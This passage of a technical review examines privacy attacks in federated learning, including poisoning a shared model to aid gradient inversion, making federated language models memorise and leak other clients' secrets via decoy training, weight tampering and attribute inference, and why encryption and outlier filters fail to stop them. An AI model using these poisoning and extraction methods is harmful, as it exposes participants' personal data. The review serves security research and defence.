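How the attacker builds the bad copy depends on what it knows. If it knows what data from every class look like, it trains on all the other classes and teaches the model never to predict the targeted one. If it has examples of the targeted class, it starts from the global model, trains it to get those examples wrong, and uses its own data to restore accuracy on the other classes. An attacker with no examples first searches for pictures that the global model would assign to the class. These pictures are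 vague and distorted, but they share enough of the class's common features to train the model not to recognize it.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on an 18-layer network and three sets of colour photographs, with batches of 8 to 32 and 10 to 50 clients, about 20% of them malicious. With ten clients and no outlier filter, they compared it with three standard inversion attacks, including those of Zhu and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues. The standard attacks recovered only noise and scored at most 0.007 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, while the new attack scored between 0.22 and 0.47. Its images also remained recognisable under four rules meant to reject malicious updates.

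The results of the grey-image test are also mixed here. Wei and colleagues report pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and their figures convert to an RMSE of 0.28 to 0.31 for the smallest pictures, which are 32 by 32 pixels and come from the CIFAR-100 dataset. That is slightly worse than the score of about 0.27 for a uniform picture in the dataset's average colour. For the two sets of larger photographs, the errors were between 0.13 and 0.23, clearly better than a blank guess. Pixel error heavily penalises a picture with the right shapes but the wrong brightness, so structural similarity is the fairer measure for the small images, and by that measure the attack recovered real content.

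Wei and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by varying the targeted class's share of the change in loss, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Reconstructions were poor when the share was small, improved as it grew and were best near 1. One CIFAR-100 picture has 3,072 values, and the 18-layer network has about 11 million parameters, so once a single picture dominates the update, the attacker has far more equations than unknowns.

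### Limits of the one-class attack

The main weakness of these tests is that most of them assume that exactly one image of the targeted class is in the round. That would be rare. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, eight honest clients would contribute 256 images from 100 equally common classes. If they draw at random, the chance that exactly one image belongs to a given class is

$$256 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{255} \approx 0.20 .$$

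In the larger test, with 40 honest clients and 1,280 images, the chance is about 1 in 30,000 because about 13 of the images would normally belong to the class.

When an attacker targets several images in one round, the reconstructions blur into each other. Wei and colleagues tested two and four target images, with 40 clients and an attacker who knew the data distribution. Structural similarity was between 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.51 for a single image under the same conditions. Features moved from one reconstruction to another when the original images looked alike, and this happened more often when one client held all of them.

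Uneven data, which is common in practice, also hurt the attack. As Wei and colleagues concentrated each class more heavily on particular clients, structural similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.15. The attack was also less effective with more clients and larger batches, although Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker could compensate by damaging the targeted class more. The attacker can't know when a suitable image will appear, so it may have to keep the model poisoned and invert every update for many rounds.

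The attackers need enough weight to move the global model. In the tests, poisoning succeeded with as few as 7.5% of clients. One dishonest member of a ten-member federation makes up 10% of the clients, so a single institution might succeed. In federated learning across phones, 7.5% is 750 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for attackers who alter updates directly.

Wei and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the attack leaves overall accuracy unaffected. Accuracy on new CIFAR-100 images was 69.8% without the attack and 70.8% when the attacker knew the whole data distribution. It fell to 62.0% when the attacker had examples of the targeted class and to 64.9% when the attacker had none. On the other two datasets, the attackers with less knowledge lowered accuracy by two to four points. The poisoned model gets every training image of the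 targeted class wrong, but with 100 classes this takes only about one point off overall accuracy. The attack involves no hidden trigger, although Shi and colleagues describe it as inserting a backdoor, which would be harder to notice. A server that checked accuracy class by class would see one class at zero.

Honest clients that hold images of the targeted class could also notice the attack, because their loss on those images would jump from near zero to 20 or more. Wei and colleagues suggest that clients check their loss every round and leave out images on which it has risen sharply. They add that dropping too many similar images would make the model worse at recognising that class.

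A client trying to recover text may have little reason to take these risks, because the attack of Shrikanth and colleagues recovers exact sentences without poisoning.

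## How poisoning makes a model memorise another client's secret

Gradient inversion and related attacks recover private data from the change between one global model and the next. Language models can also leak data because they sometimes memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them when given the right opening words. A client that exploits this needs only one copy of the trained model and no gradients, so the limit on how much text a single residual update can reveal doesn't apply.

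### What a client can extract without poisoning

*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a curious client can extract by prompting alone. Five clients fine-tuned a language model on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds. One of them then tried to extract names, addresses, birthdays and other personal details that appeared only in another client's documents. It prompted the global model with the 50 tokens before each personal detail in its own files, such as the words that introduce a date of birth. Legal documents use standard wording, so similar words come before the details in other clients' files.

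The attacker ran each of about 71,000 prompts 15 times. Across five models, it recovered 20% to 31% of the victim's 8,870 details. When it added every shorter version of each prompt, about three million in all, the share rose to 56% for one model and 54% for another. It recovered names, addresses and birthdays most often. It recovered no medication records, which are long free text that the model would have had to reproduce exactly.

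These figures overstate the threat because the attacker can't tell which outputs are real. With the 71,000 prompts, only about one output in 400 to 600 contained a new detail of the victim's, and the researchers could pick those out because they had the victim's list.

Most of the details did not come from the federation. Hu and colleagues ran the same prompts on the models before fine-tuning. The original Baichuan2 produced 2,566 of the victim's details and the fine-tuned one 2,568. They cite the 407 details that only the fine-tuned model produced as evidence of memorisation, but 405 came only from the original model, so both numbers could reflect chance differences between two rounds of sampling. The evidence is a little better for Qwen1, where the counts were 682 and 518. When Hu and colleagues replaced the personal details in the training data with asterisks and trained again, the attacker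 still recovered 2,017 details, compared with 2,034 before. They suspect that the models had already seen these public documents before the federation began. Some hits may also be lucky guesses, since 80 years contain only about 29,000 possible birth dates and the attacker collected a million outputs.

A client that only prompts the model learns little beyond what it could get from the public model, but poisoning can make the model memorise more.

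### Poisoning with the victim's record in hand

Poisoning a model so that it leaks someone else's data is older than its use on federated language models. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who adds some data to a training set once and later queries the finished model to learn whether a particular picture was in the training data. The attacker adds copies of the picture with a wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled original, if it is in the training data, an outlier with a large influence on the model. Adding correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the model would then recognise the picture whether or not the victim had it too.

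In one example, the model trained without poisoning was at least 99.98% confident that a picture of a ship showed a ship, whether or not the picture had been in the training data. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the victim's copy was in the training data and at most 2.4% if it was not. A confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the victim's copy had been used. Over many pictures, eight mislabelled copies raised the share of training pictures that the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, with one false positive per 1,000 pictures that were not in the training data.

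This attacker needs the exact picture or one very like it. The malicious client described by Nasr and colleagues also needs a record to test, and it trains the shared model to increase its loss on that record. Such attacks can confirm a suspicion about another client's training data but can't reveal unknown content.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried to extract an unknown six-digit number from a language model. The attacker knew only the words before the number. It added sentences in which a string of zeros followed those words, so that the model became confident in a wrong answer and the true number stood out. With 64 such sentences, the attacker needed a median of 230 guesses instead of 9,018. Much of the gain came from letting the attacker choose the words before the number. With fixed wording, poisoning reduced the average number of guesses about 3.5-fold instead of 16-fold.

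### Raising the loss around an unknown secret

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an attack that one client can run on a federation. The attacker knows a secret's format and the words before it, but not the secret itself. Suppose another client's data contain "SSN number for Alice is 109387344", where SSN stands for Social Security number. The attacker writes 100 decoys, each with the same opening words and a different random number. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the decoys almost certainly don't include the real one.

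The attacker then trains its copy of the model in reverse on the decoys, which makes them less likely. Meanwhile the victim trains normally on the true sentence. Together they optimise

$$\sum_{i} \ell(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j} \ell(s'_j \mid x).$$

Here $\ell(s \mid x) = -\log P(s \mid x)$ is the loss on a continuation $s$ after the words $x$, so a likely continuation has a low loss. The first sum runs over ordinary training examples, including the victim's true sentence, and training lowers it. The second runs over the decoys $s'_j$, and training raises their loss because of the minus sign. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to raising the decoys' loss.

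A model normally lowers its loss on such a sentence mostly by learning a general pattern, for instance that nine digits follow these words. This pattern makes all nine-digit numbers equally likely, so it reveals nothing about Alice. The decoys counteract the pattern, because a hundred random numbers include about ten that start with each digit, and making them all unlikely discourages digits in general after these words. The model can then fit the victim's sentence only by memorising the number in it as an exception. The attack is named after a picture of the loss as a landscape, in which the true number becomes a narrow pit surrounded by high ground.

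Al Mamun and colleagues first tested this outside federated learning, on a small version of GPT-2. After ordinary training, the model had a 7% probability of completing the sentence with the true number. Poisoning raised that to 92%.

### Why a tenth of the average is enough

In a federation, the two sums belong to different clients, and the server averages the results. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data, averaging shrinks the attacker's change to the model to a tenth, which is equivalent to dividing $\alpha$ by ten. The attack can still work after this reduction. Al Mamun and colleagues found that success depends on the secret's loss relative to that of nearby numbers, not on pushing the decoys' loss above a fixed level. In the successful cases, the secret's loss was typically between 1% and 6% of the average for nearby numbers.

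The averaging shrinks the victim's contribution as well. In a simplified example, the only possible numbers are one secret and nine decoys, all equally likely at first. A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In each round, the attacker's training lowers each decoy's score by 2 and the victim's training raises the secret's score by 2. Averaging over ten clients reduces each change to 0.2, so the gap between the secret and the decoys grows by 0.4 per round. After ten rounds the gap is 4, and the secret has a probability of $e^4/(e^4 + 9)$, or 86%. Without the attacker, the gap would be 2 and the probability 45%.

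In real networks the effects are not so neatly additive, because lowering the probability of the decoys also lowers that of similar numbers, including the secret. The victim's training then corrects the model more strongly, since the gradient on an example grows with the model's error on it. Honest clients' data correct the damage from other poisoning attacks, but they do little to counter this one because the decoys are invented and appear in nobody else's data.

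By the same reasoning, the attack would probably weaken slowly as a federation grew, needing about ten times as many rounds with a hundred equal clients. It also requires the attacker and the victim to keep taking part, which is normal among institutions but rare among phones.

### The federated test

Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten clients, one of them malicious, with 10,000 examples each. The server combined their models by plain federated averaging for 80 rounds. The attacker targeted 100 invented secrets, such as Social Security and credit card numbers, which the researchers had planted in the other clients' data. The attacker's own data consisted entirely of decoys, 100 for each secret.

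They counted how many secrets the final model gave a probability above 10%, and how many above 50%. At 10%, a secret has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten outputs. Above 50%, it is the model's most common answer, so the attacker can recognise it by asking a few times. The last two columns of the table give the average score on six standard reasoning benchmarks.

| Model (parameters) | Secrets above 10%: clean | Poisoned | Secrets above 50%: clean | Poisoned | Benchmark average: clean | Poisoned |
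|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million) | 9% | 99% | 0% | 85% | 35.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 12% | 100% | 0% | 93% | 39.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million) | 13% | 100% | 0% | 94% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 17% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| OPT (250 million) | 21% | 100% | 3% | 99% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 23% | 100% | 7% | 100% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
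| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 97% | 0% | 92% | 52.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 99% | 0% | 83% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The effect is far too large to be chance. It is most striking in the Llama models, where the clients trained only small added adapters and none of the secrets passed 10% without poisoning.

Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves the model's usefulness intact, and the scores of eight of the nine models fell by 0.6 points or less. This is weak evidence for the small models, which scored little better than guessing before the attack, so poisoning could not have lowered their scores much. Guessing would average about 37.5%, because three of the benchmarks offer two answers and three normally offer four. The two Llama 2 models are a better test, and their scores hardly changed. Llama 3.2 lost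 nearly four points, but its score rose by two points after poisoning in tests without a federation, so swings of a few points may be ordinary variation for this model. A server that watches only general accuracy would probably miss the attack.

The attack also works on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Ten clients trained three such models for 50 rounds on documents, photographs and medical forms. One client targeted 100 forms held by the others, each containing a Social Security, credit card or phone number. The attacker had the forms with the numbers missing and trained the model in reverse on random answers to questions such as "What is the SSN number of Susan B. Miller?" This raised the share of secrets recovered from 1–9% to 86–100%.

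### What the attacker must already know

Al Mamun and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing only the format of the target records, but their examples assume it knows more. To write decoys for "SSN number for Alice is", the attacker has to know that another client holds Alice's number and roughly how that client's records phrase it. In the image test, the attacker needs almost the whole form, so an attacker with a patient's medical form already has the diagnosis and learns only the missing number. An attacker could plausibly know this much when institutions share customers or patients. For instance, two banks might use the same standard form for the same person but each hold a different account number.

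Al Mamun and colleagues did not test what happens when the attacker gets the wording slightly wrong. Results from Tramèr and colleagues suggest some tolerance, since their attacker benefited from poisoning as long as it knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues also did not examine what a poisoned model answers about a person who appears in nobody's data. If it confidently made up a number, the attacker could not tell real secrets from false ones.

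The secrets were also short and had a fixed format. Changing a few digits of a nine-digit number gives a nearby wrong value, but a sentence in a doctor's note has no such obvious neighbours, so the attack may not extend to free text.

The training was also unusually long. Each client passed over its data ten times per round, so after 80 rounds it had trained on every secret in that data 800 times. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few passes. The attack may not need such long training, because 20 passes were enough in the tests without a federation. In those tests, though, the model trained on the decoys and the secret together, with no averaging to weaken the effect.

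A weaker attacker, who can alter the data on a device but not the app that trains on them, might also succeed. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attacker more common than one who can alter updates. Al Mamun and colleagues built a version of the attack that adds data without changing the training procedure. It puts a short string of specially chosen tokens before each decoy, so that ordinary training on the decoy has nearly the same effect as reverse training. Depending on the model, between 54% and 100% of the secrets then had a probability above 50%. They tested this version only outside a federation.

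### Tampering with the weights that memorise

*Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2023), also known as *FLTrojan*, describes a malicious client that knows only the words before a secret, as in Al Mamun and colleagues' attack. It is therefore unfair of Al Mamun and colleagues to present their work as the first to recover secrets that the attacker does not know, and to state that earlier attacks relied on knowing the target.

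The attack relies on two observations. First, a federated model remembers a client's unusual text best just after that client has taken part, then gradually forgets it, so global models saved during training give an attacker better material than the final model. Second, ordinary English changes all layers of a language model about equally, while phone numbers, passwords and similar text mainly change the feed-forward parts of the last few blocks.

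To find the useful rounds, the attacker fine-tunes two copies of the public model, one on ordinary sentences and one on the same sentences plus invented secrets. If the weight changes in a saved global model resemble those of the second copy and differ from those of the first, some client probably trained on secrets in that round. With a single victim, this test found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it flagged were the victim's.

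The attacker then exaggerates the memory. One method pushes the sensitive weights further in the direction in which they already differ from the copy trained on ordinary text. The other, which worked better, trains a small network on many pairs of such copies to predict how secrets change the weights, and applies the predicted change to the saved model. The attacker can do all this privately after training ends. It can also poison the federation by uploading

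$$\alpha\, G_A + (1 - \alpha)\, G_L ,$$

where $G_L$ is its honest local model and $G_A$ is the exaggerated average of the saved models from victims' rounds. This keeps reminding the global model of text that it would otherwise forget.

Rashid and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 20 of which the server drew in each of 700 rounds. They planted 200 invented secrets, including phone numbers, card numbers and addresses, and counted a secret as recovered if it was among the model's three best completions. With Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, the attacker recovered 125 secrets without poisoning and 137 with it. The highest recovery they report, 142 secrets (71%), requires a curious server that passes the victims' own models to the attacker.

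Most of the leak therefore came from watching and saving models, and poisoning added only 12 secrets. On real emails from the energy company Enron, exaggerating the weights after training gave almost no advantage over prompting the saved models unchanged, though poisoning during training still helped. The federation was larger and more realistic than the one in Al Mamun and colleagues' test, but the round-finding test covered all 700 rounds. A single client drawn at random would be present for about 140 rounds and could save only the models it received in them.

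Clients can partly defend against both attacks simply by removing secrets from their text before training. Rashid and colleagues automated this with search patterns for items such as phone numbers. The patterns caught the sensitive part of about 47% of the Enron sequences, and the number that the attacker recovered fell from 67 to 41 out of 125, with no loss of model quality. These secrets evidently came mostly from the clients' own training, whereas the public models could already produce the details in Hu and colleagues' court documents.

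### Inferring a hidden attribute

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows nearly everything about a person tries to learn one missing fact, such as whether they smoke. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2025) studies this in models that predict a number, such as a medical bill. In its strongest attack, the attacker sends the victim a slightly altered copy of the victim's own last model instead of the global one, so that the victim's model fits the victim's records ever more closely. Only a malicious server or someone who can intercept and change messages can do this, because an ordinary client doesn't control what the victim receives.

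A client could run the simplest version, which uses only the final global model. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing fact and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. Diana and colleagues proved that for a linear model and a yes-or-no fact, the share of correct answers is at least

$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2},$$

where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the victim's records and $\theta_s$ is how much the fact changes the prediction. If smoking adds $20,000 to the predicted bill and the typical error is $5,000, the attacker is right at least 75% of the time. The reason is that a wrong guess requires an error of at least half of the $20,000 on that record.

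In Diana and colleagues' neural network test, this simple version did at least as well as the best earlier passive attack, which used gradients. This is a weak comparison, because the gradient attack did no better than guessing once the victim had more than 256 records. The simple version also works on people whose records were not in the training data, provided the model predicts their bills equally well, so much of what it reveals is general knowledge about smokers.

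Poisoning makes an attacker's guess about a private detail depend on the victim's actual record. Tramèr and colleagues guessed a person's gender from a model trained on census data. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than predicting gender from the person's other details. The attacker then added copies of the record with each possible gender and the wrong income label, so that the true record became an outlier. With 16 copies, the attack identified 30% of the women instead of 1%, while wrongly labelling one man in 1,000 as a woman. A client could add such records to its own data, but the experiment did not use federated learning.

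Clients can also look for traits of a whole dataset. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), earlier work includes passive and active property inference attacks that need only a client's knowledge, and the active kind trains the model on an extra task alongside its main one. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a client that poisons the shared model's decisions on data with a chosen trait to learn whether and when that trait appears in other clients' data. In a federation of hospitals, this could reveal when a rare disease first appeared at a competing hospital, without identifying any patient.

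## Why encryption and outlier filters do not close the gap

Federations commonly use encryption to hide each client's update from a curious server, and robust aggregation to limit the damage when saboteurs send updates that look wrong. Neither stops a client from studying the global model it receives.

### What a client still receives

A training round has three steps: the server sends out the current model, the clients train it, and the server combines the results. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) places secure aggregation in the third step only, where it changes how the server obtains the sum. The server still sends the new model to the clients in readable form, so a client can subtract one model from the next. Yue and colleagues left cryptographic defences out of their experiments for this reason.

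The formal definitions allow for this leak. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a protocol as private if malicious clients and the server learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest clients' updates. It uses this sum because malicious clients can always subtract their own updates from the full total. The honest clients' sum is the residual update, so a protocol can meet the definition and still give a maliciously curious client everything it needs for gradient inversion. Rathee (2023), describing another secure aggregation system, also treats the combined update as something the protocol has to reveal.

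Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting the server add encrypted numbers without being able to read even the total. In *BlindFL*, a system by Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues (2025), only the clients can decrypt the global model, so a client in such a federation sees more than the server does.

The shared decryption key adds a risk, because a client that intercepts another's upload might be able to decrypt it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises an earlier scheme for exposing honest clients to malicious ones in this way. In *BlindFL*, a separate key distributor creates new keys for every round and releases the private key only after all the clients have uploaded. But a client that recorded another's upload could still decrypt it once the key arrived, unless the connection to the server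 was separately encrypted.

Trusted hardware is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. On the server, it hides updates from the operator, but clients still have to receive the new model. On the clients' devices, it could hide the model from their owners. That might suit a keyboard app, but not drug companies, which join a federation to get the model.

Encryption also makes a poisoner harder to catch because, as Le and colleagues explain, detection depends on the differences between updates that privacy protection is meant to hide.

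### Checking updates that the server can't read

Some protocols let the server check an encrypted update without seeing it, usually against a norm bound, which limits the update's length or its largest entry. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system in which each client sends commitments, which hide the update's numbers from the server and prevent the client from changing them. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the numbers respect the bound without learning anything else about them. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

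A norm bound limits the size of the update an attacker can send. In the earlier example of sign flipping, nine honest clients sent 1 for some parameter, and the attacker kept the model from learning by sending −9. Lycklama and colleagues suggest a bound of 1.5 times the median length of the updates. The attacker can then send at most −1.5, and the average is (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75. The model still learns at three quarters of the normal speed, so an attacker who wants to keep it badly trained gains much less.

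Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds against backdoors. Without a bound, one client out of 30 or 40 could implant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. A bound stopped this, but it did not stop a client that took part in every round and targeted rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style. The backdoor worked on half of these inputs after 75 rounds for a digit classifier and after 500 rounds for a classifier of colour photographs. Honest clients have few examples of rare inputs, so their training does little to correct the model.

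In the attack of Al Mamun and colleagues, which makes a model memorise another client's secret, the decoys also appear in nobody else's data and the attacker also keeps taking part. A norm bound would therefore probably slow the attack but not stop it. Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely in practice, because an attacker would need more than 1% of a very large population of devices. But in a small federation of institutions, a single dishonest member makes up far more than 1% of the participants.

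The amount of data clients must upload for these checks has fallen quickly. Bell and colleagues compare upload sizes per client when 1,000 clients train a model with about 262,000 parameters. An unprotected update takes 705 kilobytes, while *RoFL* needs more than 51 megabytes. They estimate that *EIFFeL*, in which clients verify pieces of each other's updates, would need 240 gigabytes. One version of *ACORN* needs about one megabyte, but it can only detect a cheater and abandon the round, so a single client could block training. A second version removes the cheater's update and needs 1.35 megabytes, but takes many rounds of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cuts the number of message rounds from between 9 and 13 to three.

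Ma and colleagues guarantee that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range. This guarantee covers only what clients contribute, so a curious client that sends an honest update passes every check and receives the same model as everyone else.

### Sending only part of each update

*BlindFL* is unusual among encrypted designs because Gronberg and colleagues explicitly consider a client that poisons the model to recover other clients' data, as in the attack of Wei and colleagues. They limit what each client sends. Every client still decrypts the whole global model, but the server asks each one for only some of its parameter matrices, the tables of weights and lists of biases that make up a network. If the model has $M$ matrices, $c$ clients take part and the server wants $p$ copies of each matrix, each client sends

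$$N = \left\lceil \frac{M p}{c} \right\rceil$$

of them, chosen at random. With 10 matrices, 10 clients and five copies, each client sends five. The attacker then sees only part of the gradient that any one image produced.

To test this, Gronberg and colleagues gave the attacker an extreme advantage by assuming that poisoning had perfectly isolated the gradient of a single image, apart from the layers the victim hadn't sent. They then ran the gradient inversion attack of Geiping and colleagues on an untrained nine-layer network, 15 times for each number of layers sent. The quality of the reconstructed images fell steeply as the victim withheld more layers, and they recommend that clients send at most two thirds of their layers. Sending less reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. When clients sent a fifth of their matrices instead of all of them, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.4% on handwritten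 digits and from 78.7% to 75.9% on colour photographs.

This protection is incomplete, however. If a network starts with a fully connected layer, the division described in the first section recovers a single input from that layer's weights and biases, even if other layers are missing. The server also makes a new random choice of layers each round, so a client that trains on the same image repeatedly will eventually reveal every layer, though at different stages of training.

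Partial uploads also mean that fewer clients contribute to each matrix. Suppose there are ten clients and the server wants two copies of each matrix. The attacker sends two matrices, and only one other client sends each of them. The attacker can subtract its own copy from the average and recover that client's matrix exactly. If every client uploaded every matrix, the attacker could recover only the combined contribution of the nine others. Gronberg and colleagues recommend collecting copies from half the clients, which here would mean that four other clients contribute to each matrix the attacker sends.

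### How outlier filters choose

Robust aggregation can also reduce the number of people whose data contributes to the global update. Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters, and hospital E is the attacker.

| Hospital | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) |
| B | (3, 2) |
| C | (2, 1) |
| D, with unusual patients | (7, 4) |
| E, the attacker | (−8, −5) |

The plain average is (0.8, 1.0), far from the honest hospitals' average of (3, 2.5). Three common filters handle the attack differently.

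The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. This is 2 for the first parameter, from C, and 2 for the second, from B. The result, (2, 2), does not match any client's update.

Krum chooses one whole update. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the number of clients minus the expected number of attackers minus two, which is two here. C's nearest neighbours are B, at a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, and A, at 4 + 4 = 8, so C scores 10. B scores 12, A 18, D 54 and E 264. C has the lowest score, so its update, (2, 1), becomes the global update.

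DnC, short for "divide and conquer", subtracts the average from every update, finds the direction in which the updates differ most, and scores each update by the square of its distance along that direction. E scores about 113, D about 47 and the others less than 6. If DnC removes one update, it removes E, and the average is (3, 2.5), the same as the average of the honest updates. If it removes two, it also removes D, the hospital with unusual patients, and the global update reflects only A, B and C. With a large model, DnC computes the scores from a random sample of the parameters.

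Of these rules, Krum exposes the most to a client trying to reconstruct data. It gives the attacker one client's unmixed update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide from the server, although the attacker doesn't learn whose update it is. In the earlier GPT-2 example, four clients' combined update covered too many tokens for the attack in *DAGER*. Krum would pass on a single update covering 512 tokens, which the attack can handle.

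The median should be harder to invert. Gradient inversion relies on the same few examples having produced every number in the gradient, but the median takes its numbers from different clients.

### Tests with filters in place

Yue and colleagues ran their reconstruction attack against these three filters and against FreqFed, which groups updates by their broad patterns and averages the largest group. They used the same ten clients and unevenly divided images as before. The table gives the final accuracy when the attacker only watched and when it sent sign-flipped updates.

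| Filter | Digits, watching | Clothing, watching | Digits, sign flipping | Clothing, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 72.7% | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| FreqFed | 74.7% | 55.4% | 67.2% | 51.2% |
| Median | 63.3% | 60.5% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 47.9% | 53.2% | 43.1% |

When the attacker only watched, every filter made the model less accurate and helped the attacker by lowering the reconstruction error. The loss of accuracy is unsurprising with such uneven data. Krum, for example, builds each new model from one client, which may hold data from only two or three of the ten classes.

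Against sign flipping, the filters usually restored some accuracy, but their effect on privacy varied. The median protected the other clients on the clothing images by raising the reconstruction error above its level with no filter. Accuracy with the median was almost the same whether the attacker poisoned or only watched, which suggests that the median cancelled the poisoning. DnC also recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it sometimes made reconstruction easier than with no filter.

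Yue and colleagues predicted that filters would help the attacker whether they failed or succeeded. A filter that fails leaves the poisoning in place, and one that succeeds reduces the number of contributors, which should make reconstruction easier. The median's result on clothing images is a counterexample.

Slower training and fewer contributors are both likely causes of the lower error, and the tests don't separate them. The number of contributors does seem to matter under Krum. Under plain averaging, the attacker faced 11 to 16 unknown pixels for every number in the update. Under Krum, the attacker faces fewer than two if clients reuse one batch for all their local steps, because one client's batch contains only 78,400 pixels.

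Yue and colleagues then combined the filters with the noise of local differential privacy, which sometimes helped. On the clothing images under sign flipping, adding noise to DnC and the median raised the reconstruction error above that of the same filters alone. With a watching attacker, however, the error was still lower than in a federation with no defences. Krum with noise also left the error below that level against both the backdoor and sign flipping. It was the least accurate combination against both attacks, and under the backdoor it reached only 17.6% on clothing, where guessing gives 10%. Krum's selection also changes the noise guarantee, because it passes on one client's noise instead of everyone's.

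Yue and colleagues state in their abstract that a wrongly chosen defence can improve the reconstructed images by 10–15%, but they give no table for this figure and do not define image quality. If they mean a reduction in pixel error, the gain is small and the images were poor to begin with. Assuming the same pixel scale as before, a 15% reduction would lower the watching attacker's error after ten rounds to 0.333 on clothing images, about 6% better than a uniform grey picture, and to 0.247 on digits, about 20% better than grey.

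The accuracy figures also vary between tables. For the backdoor attack on the digits dataset with no defence, Yue and colleagues report 57.3% in one table and between 67% and 69% in three others. They give reconstruction errors for the filters only as curves, without the spread between runs. The direction of the effect with a watching attacker is plausible because it appeared with all four filters on both datasets, but the size is uncertain.

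### When the filter works perfectly

In the five-hospital example, DnC removed the update from the attacker, hospital E, and produced the honest average, (3, 2.5). Under plain averaging, E could have calculated the same average by subtracting its own update, so a perfect filter gives the attacker the same information without the subtraction.

The outlier filter removes the attacker's influence on the next model. The honest clients then train on an uncorrupted model, so their next updates reveal no more than usual, and the maliciously curious client becomes an ordinary curious one. This matters for Wei and colleagues' attack, which needs a damaged class, and for Al Mamun and colleagues' attack on memorised secrets. It makes no difference to Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which recovers exact sentences without poisoning.

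To stop a client from watching, the server has to stop sending it the model. It could expel clients whose updates it keeps rejecting, but in the example it would expel D, the honest hospital with unusual patients, right after E. An expelled attacker might also rejoin under a new identity, though this is hard for an institution. The server also has no reason to expel a client that never sends a false update.

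Running such filters on encrypted updates doesn't close the gap. According to *PriRoAgg* (2024), earlier protocols of this kind leaked information about individual clients through intermediate results. PriRoAgg's protocol reveals only combined statistics of the clients' updates, but these include the aggregated update, which is what a curious client uses.

### The price of privacy and robustness together

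A federation can add noise to protect its members and filter updates to resist saboteurs, but the two interfere with each other. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy the combination must cost. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ records each, of which up to $f$ are malicious, and a model with $d$ parameters. Each honest client's records have differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ against the server and all other clients. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the training error of any such method is at least

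$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n} .$$

The first term is the error from privacy alone. More parameters need more noise, and more clients or records dilute it. The last term is the error from robustness alone, where $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. An attacker can hide among those differences, as hospital E could by imitating hospital D. The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy and robustness. Noise also makes honest updates differ more, so a false update is harder to detect.

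The extra error is usually small. The middle term is $f/d$ times the first, so with one attacker and 44,000 parameters it is 1/44,000 of the error from privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues reached the bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for well-behaved loss functions with a new aggregation rule. Their guarantee for the median is worse by a factor of $d$ in the middle term.

The theorem gives the loss of accuracy for a fixed privacy guarantee, so it doesn't show that filters make data leak. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, measured how well one attack worked. The theorem also assumes a curious server, so each client has to protect its own data, whereas Yue and colleagues assume a trustworthy server. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work which found that privacy and robustness are mutually beneficial when the server is not curious.

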